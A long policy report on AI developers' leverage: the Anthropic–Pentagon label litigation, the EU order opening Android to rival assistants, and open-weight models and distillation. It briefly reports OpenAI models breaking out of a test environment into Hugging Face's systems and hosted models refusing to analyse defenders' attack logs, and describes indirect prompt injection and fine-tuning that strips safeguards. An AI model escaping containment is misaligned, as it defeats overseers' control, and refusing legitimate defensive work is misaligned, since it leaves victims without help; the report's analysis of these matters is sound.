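| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person", on the majority's reading |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March 2026 | Request to suspend the label refused, 8 April 2026 |
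| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin's injunction in March suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the label under section 3252. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, rejecting only the claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech, relying largely on Michael's memo, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond. She ruled that section 3252 did not cover a company that stated its terms openly, and that it gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic.

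Neither of Lin's rulings protected Anthropic's conditions. She said both times that the Pentagon was free to use another supplier, provided that it did so lawfully, so Anthropic could win on every point and still lose the Pentagon's business.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. In April it declined to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

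Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion in case No. 26-1049, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Much of the case depended on two verbs in section 4713. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, in the majority's reading, to "manipulate" a system can simply mean to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. Anthropic trains Claude to behave in certain ways, including declining some tasks. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so on this reading the company's conduct fits the definition even if everyone accepts that its intentions are good.

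Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the court rejected Anthropic's other arguments. The lack of a kill switch didn't settle the matter, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and couldn't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Hegseth didn't have to examine every contractor's use of Claude before choosing a clean break. Any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later made its case, which Hegseth rejected in June. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation.

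Lin had looked at the same events and reached the opposite conclusion about speech. Lin thought the Pentagon would not have imposed the label if Anthropic had refused the clause in private, because the private talks had been respectful and Michael was still trying to reach a deal the day after the designation. The majority thought the refusal was reason enough for the label. There is less conflict over the statutes, since Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252.

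Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A supplier that openly enforces its contract does not fit that description. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

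CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agrees with Henderson and thinks the ruling puts ordinary licence terms at risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, took the Pentagon's side after Lin's decision in August. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't build its plans around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

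Thayer's concern, which the majority shared, is most convincing for refusals that come from training, because an officer may not discover one until Claude declines a task at a bad moment. It is much weaker for the two written bans, because the Pentagon knew about them for two years and could plan to use other software for autonomous weapons. The majority's definition covers both, so a developer gains nothing under it by putting its limits in a contract, where the customer can read them.

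Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected an appeal against the August ruling as well.

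### What rival suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. Amodei was hardly a neutral judge, but the Pentagon had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records it released after a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The request doesn't establish what OpenAI delivered.

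Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. The argument over Claude had started with this portal. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts, so these companies probably accepted some version of it, though they may have negotiated limits elsewhere in their contracts. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

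Replacing Claude took longer than signing new contracts. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the final stage of the move for classified work, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement. That delay roughly indicates how hard it was for the Pentagon to switch. The difficulty gave Anthropic more time, but it was not enough to make the Pentagon accept the two bans.

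### How the two disputes compare

Anthropic had far more technical control over its subscribers than over the Pentagon. It ran the servers that OpenCode's users depended on, so it could check which program was sending requests and block it. It did this months before it sent OpenCode a legal demand. Once the Pentagon had a working copy of Claude Gov, Anthropic could withhold only future versions and contracts. Even its ability to withhold those was in doubt in February, when Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon and Trump warned of criminal consequences if the company didn't help during the phase-out.

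Still, both sets of customers had a substitute. OpenCode's users could move to Codex without changing programs, and the Pentagon already had contracts with three competitors. Anthropic could stop subscribers from running overnight loops on Claude at a flat fee, and it could decline to supply Claude for autonomous weapons, but it could not stop either group from using another company's models for the same purpose.

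The customers differed most in how they could retaliate against Anthropic. An unhappy subscriber could cancel and complain on X, while the government could make other customers nervous. A contractor with no objection to either ban might still leave because its biggest customer objected. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the label, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

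These cases show that a developer which controls a leading model cannot always make customers accept its conditions. They don't show how often customers give in, because disputes become public when somebody refuses, and the many businesses that accept Anthropic's usage policy leave no court record. Both cases also involve a company that had more demand than it could easily serve and could withstand losing some customers. A smaller developer might have given in to the Pentagon in January, and one with more spare capacity might never have blocked OpenCode. The subscription dispute was mainly about price, so it is weak evidence of how long users would tolerate a rule that existed only for safety.

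A later development suggests that a model's quality matters more than contract terms. In April, with Lin's injunction in force, Anthropic was offering its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use it, and Amodei was discussing further cooperation with the White House. The Pentagon could replace Claude for general work, but at least one of its agencies still wanted Mythos. The conditions that agency accepted in return are not public.

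## The European order to open Android to rival assistants

The European Union has ordered Google to let rival AI assistants use functions of its Android phone system that it had largely reserved for its own assistant, Gemini. Google may keep some conditions on access. For example, it may require rivals to pass a safety check before they can use the most sensitive functions.

### The duty and its exception

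The Digital Markets Act, an EU law of 2022, places duties on "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses need to reach their customers. The Act has covered Android since September 2023. Article 6(7) requires the owner of an operating system to give other companies' services effective access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features that its own services use.

The same article lets the owner take measures to protect the "integrity" of the system, but they must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the owner must justify them. The argument over the Android order is largely about what counts as integrity and who decides whether a rival threatens it.

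The European Commission, which enforces the Act, can specify what a gatekeeper must do to comply. It opened a procedure to do this for Android on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted the final order on 16 July. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the procedure does not judge whether Google has broken the law, so it carries no fine. But the order is binding, and companies that breach the Act can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, according to SpaceDaily.

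### What Google must open

In July, the think tank Bruegel published an analysis of the April draft, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026). It describes four things an assistant needs: the user has to be able to call it, and it has to know what the user is doing, act in other apps and get enough computing power. Google had reserved something for Gemini in each of these areas. For example, only the default assistant could search the data that apps store centrally on the phone, and a phone could have only one default. People could install a rival as an ordinary app, but it couldn't do the most useful things.

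The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open. It lets Google restrict five of them to assistants that meet safety conditions.

| Group | Feature | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
| Invocation | Constant listening for a wake word | No |
| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
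| Context | Context-aware intelligence, such as unprompted suggestions | Yes |
| Context | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Action | Structured integration: using tasks an app offers, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Action | Screen automation: operating an app as a person would | Yes |
| Action | System integration, such as changing phone settings | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano | No |
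| Resources | The rival's own models, run on the phone | No |
| Resources | Running in the background | No |

*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal analysis of the order, counts 12 features, compared with 13 in the April draft. The Commission's grouping gives 11. Neither count includes "proactive suggestions", which was a separate feature in the draft and which the Commission now describes as part of context-aware intelligence. The counts differ because the Commission puts access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, under structured integration, while *Keeping the Gate* counts it as a twelfth feature. The analysis says this feature was renamed "features for access to resources", but that is the title of the whole fourth group and was already in the draft. The difference seems to be in labelling rather than in what Google has to open.

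### The case for acting early

Scott Morton argues that phones are a bottleneck because most people carry only one. A rival assistant that can't work properly on that phone loses users and the experience that would help it improve. Google once paid Apple about 36% of its search revenue from Apple devices to be their default search engine, and American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to deal with the resulting monopoly. Scott Morton thinks it is easier to stop Google from repeating this with AI than to fix the problem afterward, and that guaranteed access to Android would attract AI companies to Europe.

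The comparison with search has limits. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a sceptical commentary on the order, points out that ChatGPT and Claude have plenty of users without this access. That could change if people come to expect an assistant to act inside their other apps.

Scott Morton predicted that the order would prevent a monopoly if the Commission finalised and enforced it "as drafted". The final order is more lenient towards Google than the draft. It moved most deadlines from January to August 2027 and set up a detailed certification regime for the five restricted features, which include most of what a rival needs to match Gemini.

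### The safety gate

Google may require an assistant's developer to show that it meets standards of privacy, security and integrity before the assistant can use a restricted feature. These conditions must be objective and apply equally to all applicants, and Google may not add commercial ones.

According to Wolters Kluwer, the order describes the conditions only in broad terms, and Google has to fill in the details:

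- The assistant needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it work out what the user wants and act on it independently.
- It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", the dangers that come from software acting on its own.
- Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists them.

The first condition has little to do with safety, because an assistant that follows a short list of fixed commands might be harder to misuse than Gemini and still not meet it.

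Either Google or an outside certifier decides whether an assistant qualifies. The Commission describes the outside certifiers as independent, but Google approves them. Google can also revoke a certificate. A developer can appeal to a body that Google appoints.

Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant from the restricted features if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer complains that the order doesn't make clear how strong this evidence must be, and notes that Google's existing tools for disabling apps have produced false alarms.

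The certificate requirement also doesn't cover some sensitive features. An assistant can receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen without a certificate if the user consents, on the same terms as for Google's own services. Its developer must obey EU privacy law. Google can still take other measures that are strictly necessary to protect Android's integrity.

### One assistant, from application to shopping

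Suppose a French start-up wants its assistant to do people's grocery shopping. Google has to publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027, and the start-up can object to any it considers unfair. Google must publish the final conditions by 1 May and accept applications from that date. If the start-up applies on 1 May, the assessment must be finished within four weeks. The start-up can test the new functions before release, with technical help from Google.

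Google must include the 11 features in Android 18, the next major release, by 1 August 2027. A customer could then install a rival assistant, agree to let it control other apps and ask it to order everything on a shopping list. The assistant would open the list in a separate virtual window and read it. It would then open the supermarket's app in the same way and order each item while the customer does something else.

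The supermarket can choose whether its app offers a ready-made "add to basket" task, which the assistant could use instead of imitating a person's taps. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent, so it is unclear whether the supermarket could block the assistant.

The customer may also have to choose one assistant to listen for a wake word. Google has until 1 August 2028, and the release of Android 19, to let several listen at once.

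Google might want a rival's assistant to ask the customer before it pays. The order forbids extra steps that make a rival's access less effective than Google's own, so Google would probably have to make Gemini ask too. Under such an order, a platform owner can keep a safety rule if it also applies the rule to its own assistant.

In an attack called indirect prompt injection, a fraudster could hide instructions in a product description for the assistant to send the customer's address to a stranger. If the assistant followed them, Google could try to suspend it, though the start-up might reply that an unfixed weakness is not a "practice". Even if the suspension stood, it would cover only the restricted features, so the assistant could stay on the phone and keep listening for its wake word.

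### What the Commission told Apple

In March 2025 the Commission issued a similar order to Apple about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission held that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7). Apple could not exclude companies merely because it didn't trust them, since trust was "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control". The Commission also found that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access, leaving integrity as the only ground.

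Google, by contrast, may test rivals for privacy and security as well as integrity, and some of its conditions concern the developer's reputation. Wolters Kluwer calls this a "blatant contradiction". The two orders are hard to reconcile on the law alone, because both apply the same sentence of the same article.

The Android order may also be harder to police. For one wireless feature, the Apple order set exact figures for delay and bandwidth. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* found the April draft for Android less clear about performance. The final version also dropped some API requirements. For example, the draft required Google to create or open an API through which rivals could register their wake words, but the final order requires only "the ability" to register them. A rival can test a published API from outside and report any fault. Without one, the Commission may have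 to run its own tests to check whether a rival's access works as well as Gemini's.

### Whether agents need a stricter gate

Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission probably sees agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices. Someone who takes control of a pair of headphones may be able to listen in, while someone who takes control of an agent may be able to read the owner's email and then act in the owner's banking app.

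Apple (2026) made the fullest case for caution in its response to the April draft. It argued that consent screens are not enough, because users can't foresee how permissions given to several apps will interact, and that encryption doesn't help if the assistant already has permission to see the decrypted data. In Apple's view, only the operating system can enforce limits across every app.

Apple therefore proposed that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent built into the operating system, which would carry out the permitted ones. In the shopping example, the start-up's assistant would ask Google's agent to order the groceries instead of controlling the supermarket's app itself. This would create a permission step that no assistant could skip. Google would also be able to see its rivals' requests, and their best features would depend on the quality of Google's agent.

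Apple was defending its own interests, since the Commission could impose similar terms on iPhones. Scott Morton answers that users are asking for assistants that read their email. This is weak, because a user who lets an assistant read email hasn't agreed to let a fraudster direct it. Scott Morton's better answer is that gatekeepers can set standards for the companies that want access, and the Commission adopted it in its final order.

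Prompt injection threatens Gemini too, since it reads the same web pages and messages. Opening Android adds risk mainly because more assistants, some of them less carefully built, will get powerful access. That risk justifies testing the assistants, but not letting a competitor choose the testers and the appeal body. The Commission could have given both jobs to a public agency.

### Google's objections and the appeal

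Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already use Android's functions safely, with phone makers helping to vet them, and that the order gives outside apps powerful permissions without this safeguard. The certification regime partly answers this objection for the five restricted features, but the objection is stronger for live microphone and camera input, which needs no certificate. Phone makers also sell preinstallation, however, so they may reject an assistant for offering too little money rather than for being unsafe.

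On 29 September 2026 Google confirmed that it had appealed against the order. Its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said the order would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reported that the case would go to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. The appeal was apparently still pending in early December. An appeal to this court does not suspend an order unless the court agrees to suspend it, so Google has to keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines.

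### What Google keeps

The order bars Google from reserving the 11 features for Gemini. If Google improves one of them, it must give rivals the improvement at the same time. But Google still designs the interfaces, because the order specifies what access must achieve and mostly leaves the technical method to Google.

Google also keeps considerable control over who may use the restricted features. Although it opened Android under orders, it will be able to stop a careless assistant from operating other apps, because every assistant on an Android phone has to go through Google's software. Anthropic, which gave MCP away voluntarily, can't stop a careless client from using it. Android users also can't avoid the certification rule by switching to another outside assistant.

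Google has much less control over how recipients end up using the data. Once the start-up has copied a customer's shopping list to its own servers, Google can't see what happens to it. The Commission dealt with this problem more directly in a second order on the same day, which requires Google to share search data with rival search engines. PPC Land's *EU forces 90 dominant Google to share its search data* reports that recipients may not pass the data on or use it to train general-purpose AI models, and must undergo yearly independent audits. A regulator can therefore limit how recipients use the data it forces a company to share, and have auditors check that they comply.

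### What depends on 2027

The gate's effect will depend on conditions Google hasn't published yet. Strict conditions could keep out small developers with safe products, while loose ones could admit assistants that a fraudster can easily hijack. It is also unclear whether four weeks is long enough to find such weaknesses.

Rivals may not want the access. Daring Fireball considers this the most likely outcome because the new functions will exist only on Android in the EU. Apple had to let other companies' browser engines run on iPhones in the EU, but none has appeared. Google might also remove Gemini's special access in Europe instead of sharing it, though Daring Fireball doubts that the order permits this.

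Once certification begins, the most useful evidence would be how many applicants Google rejects, why it rejects them, and whether certified assistants cause more harm than Gemini does. Outsiders may struggle to get this evidence. Google must regularly report its progress to the Commission, but the final order requires it to supply a publishable version automatically only for its final report on each feature, and for other reports only when the Commission asks.

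## Substitutes: open-weight models and distillation

Every assistant on an Android phone has to go through Google's software, but if OpenAI or Anthropic refuses someone, that person can take the same prompt to another company's model or an open-weight one. The effect of the refusal depends largely on how good that other model is.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually express the gap as the time since hosted models reached the level of the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with a general index designed for comparing models of different ages. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the hosted model Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American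 open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line to predict when the gap between open-weight and closed models would close. On that date, open-weight models were still three months behind.

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading hosted models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it measured the time back to the latest date on which the leading hosted model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. When it instead required the open-weight model to score higher than the earlier hosted model, the average gap rose to six months.

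Most of these scores come from public tests, which developers can train their models to do well on. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. It adds that private testers often use open models through outside hosts, which may run them poorly and make the gap look wider than it is.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this Chinese open-weight model scored 75% on a public test of fixing software bugs, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so a poor hosting service can't explain these results. The unpublished test may simply be harder, but a customer with unfamiliar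 work would probably also notice the difference between the models.

For safety, the results on hacking matter more than the general ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched hosted models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that a newer model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

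The latest test came on 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security and concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Gap to hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
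| Raschka, general index, 3 December 2026 | Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months on average |
| Barry, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's launch to the release of Kimi's weights |

Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Hosted models had made an unusually large jump that spring, and open-weight models had not yet made a similar one.

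### Ergo and the price of a substitute

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks on a coding test drawn from Amazon's own businesses, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo cost $1.41 per task, a tenth of what Opus 5.5 cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Failed tasks also cost money. If Opus 5.5 costs about $14 per task, each passed task costs roughly $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus, so Ergo is still nearly eight times cheaper. These figures exclude the time people spend finding and repairing failures, which will cost some firms more than the model.

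How Ergo compares with Opus 5.5 depends heavily on the test. Ergo won by 74.2% to 71.3% on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but scored 20.5% to Opus's 60.1% on Amazon's set of very long tasks. A firm with short, routine jobs already has a cheap substitute, while one that leaves agents working for days does not. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien gave both models the same podcast transcript to summarise. Ergo cost at most 35 cents and Opus $1.04. Both finished the job, but Opus supplied more checked links and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. One transcript is weak evidence, but many customers will run a similar trial before they switch.

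Most people can't run the best open models at home, even though anyone can download them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill 3 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Most users will therefore rent such a model from a hosting company. Hosting is a large business. One host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

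A host can keep logs and close accounts, as OpenAI does, but it doesn't have to, and a customer it refuses can try another host. Amazon has kept some influence over large hosts by requiring a separate agreement before they can offer Ergo. Models small enough to run on consumer hardware don't need a host at all, and they are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that they match the best models from a year earlier or less.

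### How distillation works

A developer can also help create its own substitute by selling access to its model. Suppose a company wants its own model to repair software better. It sends many thousands of bug reports to the developer's stronger model, saves the repairs, and discards those that fail its tests. It then trains its own model to produce the remaining repairs when given the same reports. The company never sees the stronger model's weights, and each request looks like an ordinary purchase.

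The copy is partial because the new model learns mainly what the questions covered. The company can leave refusals out of the training data, so distillation can transfer an ability without the stronger model's safeguards.

Developers have several defences, all of which affect honest customers:

- **Terms of use** forbid training competing models. Courts may not enforce them, but a careful university may still abandon a harmless project.
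- **Identity checks** make new accounts harder to open. They also turn away people who lack the right documents or don't want to send a selfie. They may not stop a determined company, which can work through accounts that other people have opened.
- **Hidden reasoning** deprives a rival of the most instructive training material, and deprives customers of a way to check the model's work.
- **Detection** looks for suspicious patterns of use. A firm that tests its product with thousands of similar prompts may produce the same pattern.

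Distillation is difficult to detect. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, according to Lawfare, or fewer than 700 per account. A busy programmer could easily send as many. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them used for distillation, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 23,000 distillers and 100,000 honest customers. The filter's figures are invented, but any filter has this problem when distillers are rare.

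### The accusation against six Chinese firms

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused these firms of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies objected to the scale and concealment of the distillation, not to distillation itself, which *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) calls legitimate and widely used. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the advisory listed which models each firm had targeted and how it had concealed its requests.

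China disputed the claims the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026), which also quoted the agencies as saying the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation in an April White House memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. According to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memo marked the start of a new round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's open models.

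People who accept that distillation happened still disagree about how important it was. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, gave theft a smaller role. Just Security quotes him calling it "part of the reason for the rapid progress" of Chinese models.

The public figures don't show how much distillation improved Kimi or GLM. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens of answers from American models can't have supplied most of what Kimi or GLM contains. But a little good material late in training can improve a model a lot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns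 to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The gap in hacking ability had not widened much by December, though Moonshot could have been using older data.

The advisory doesn't accuse Amazon of covert distillation, yet Amazon built Ergo, a model about six months behind the leaders. So even if American developers blocked every covert distiller, their customers would still have a fairly close substitute.

### The quarrel over open weights

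Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* presents this argument alongside the reply that open models are meant to remove this control, so that no single company can decide who uses a model or how. Amodei is right on the facts. AISI, which also values open models for research, describes the risk of misuse after release as "persistent and irreversible".

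The chip maker Nvidia answered with the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia says defenders respond too slowly when they can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, hosted models then refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models instead.

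The example is evidence against refusing requests without distinguishing victims from attackers. It is weaker evidence for releasing the newest models, because Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was months behind them. A hosted service could also approve defenders in advance, though a small company is unlikely to apply before it has been attacked. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

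Supporters of open-weight models also want to disperse power. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, worried that research would suffer if Americans lost access to Chinese models. In reply to this kind of argument, Shevlane pointed out that users of an open model gain no say over what others do with it. They do, however, gain protection from a supplier that closes their account or changes its terms.

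The companies' positions match their financial interests fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they and their partners can run, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so it benefits from each additional model. Amazon gives Ergo away and charges customers who want Amazon to host it. OpenAI fits the pattern less clearly because it has released open weights of its own, joined Google, Microsoft and Meta in signing a letter in favour of open models, and asked Washington for a national framework to manage the risks. Anthropic did not sign the letter. These interests don't make any of the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to AISI, which sells nothing.

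The US government has so far not restricted open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours openness, says that the government debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

### Does restriction push the risk elsewhere?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models may reduce oversight more than danger. Gomes expects people who can't get open models legally and have no supervised alternative to turn to informal copies, foreign clouds and suppliers not bound by Western rules. Countries without their own computing power would lose most, and only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the necessary chips.

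The evidence for displacement is weaker than the argument for it. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which shows that some buyers evade controls, but not how many gave up or how much the delay hurt them. In a survey of 302 security managers, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Those employees were mostly breaking their employers' rules, and a chatbot's developer could still see what they typed. Gomes also points to the two million models on Hugging Face, but their number grew while nobody was restricting them. The paper cites no study that compares harm before and after a restriction on weights.

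Gomes's point about fine-tuning (further training) is stronger. Researchers removed safeguards from one of OpenAI's hosted models by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this, but OpenAI could still screen the examples, test the altered model or shut down the service. Meta can do none of these things with a downloaded copy of Llama.

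The paper proposes building checks into chips so that the hardware could report or limit certain work, whatever model it was running. That would restore a point of control that open weights remove. But Gomes acknowledges that existing chips lack the feature, and the smugglers the paper describes would have good reason to prefer chips without it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* is most persuasive on restriction by one country. If American developers withheld their weights while Moonshot published its own, a user who wanted an open model would download Kimi. Amazon would lose that customer without making anyone safer. The argument doesn't apply to a model that is ahead of every open rival, because the user has no open equivalent yet.

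### New dangers and old ones

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 from its launch in June, and an open model of similar hacking ability was available by November. The restriction therefore delayed wide access to that level of ability by about five months. AISI regards such a delay as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to prepare, by finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers get the same help without safeguards.

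Whether five months is enough depends on how fast repairs reach users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. A browser developer can ship such fixes in days, but hospitals and factories with old equipment may need years to get repairs in place. A lead of a few months changes little for them unless someone pays for the upgrade.

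Closed models have already lost their lead over open-weight models in older abilities. Open-weight models downloaded in 2025 can write a convincing phishing email or a thousand fake reviews, and no developer can take them back. OpenAI may still want to refuse such requests, to catch careless offenders and avoid taking part, but it shouldn't expect its refusals to make fake reviews scarce.

### What the gap leaves out

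Let h be a malicious user's chance of success with the best hosted model, o the chance with the best open one and b the chance with no AI. If a share a of the people refused move to the open model and the rest give up on AI, refusing them lowers the average chance of success by

h − [a × o + (1 − a) × b]

In this example, h is 40% and b is 5%, which are again invented numbers. If the open model gives a 20% chance of success (o) and 90% of people switch to it (a), refusal lowers success by 21.5 percentage points. If the open model is as good as the hosted one, the reduction falls to 3.5 points. But if it is as good and only 30% of people switch, the reduction is 24.5 points, larger than in the first case. Benchmarks help to estimate h and o, but not a, which hosted developers can't observe either.

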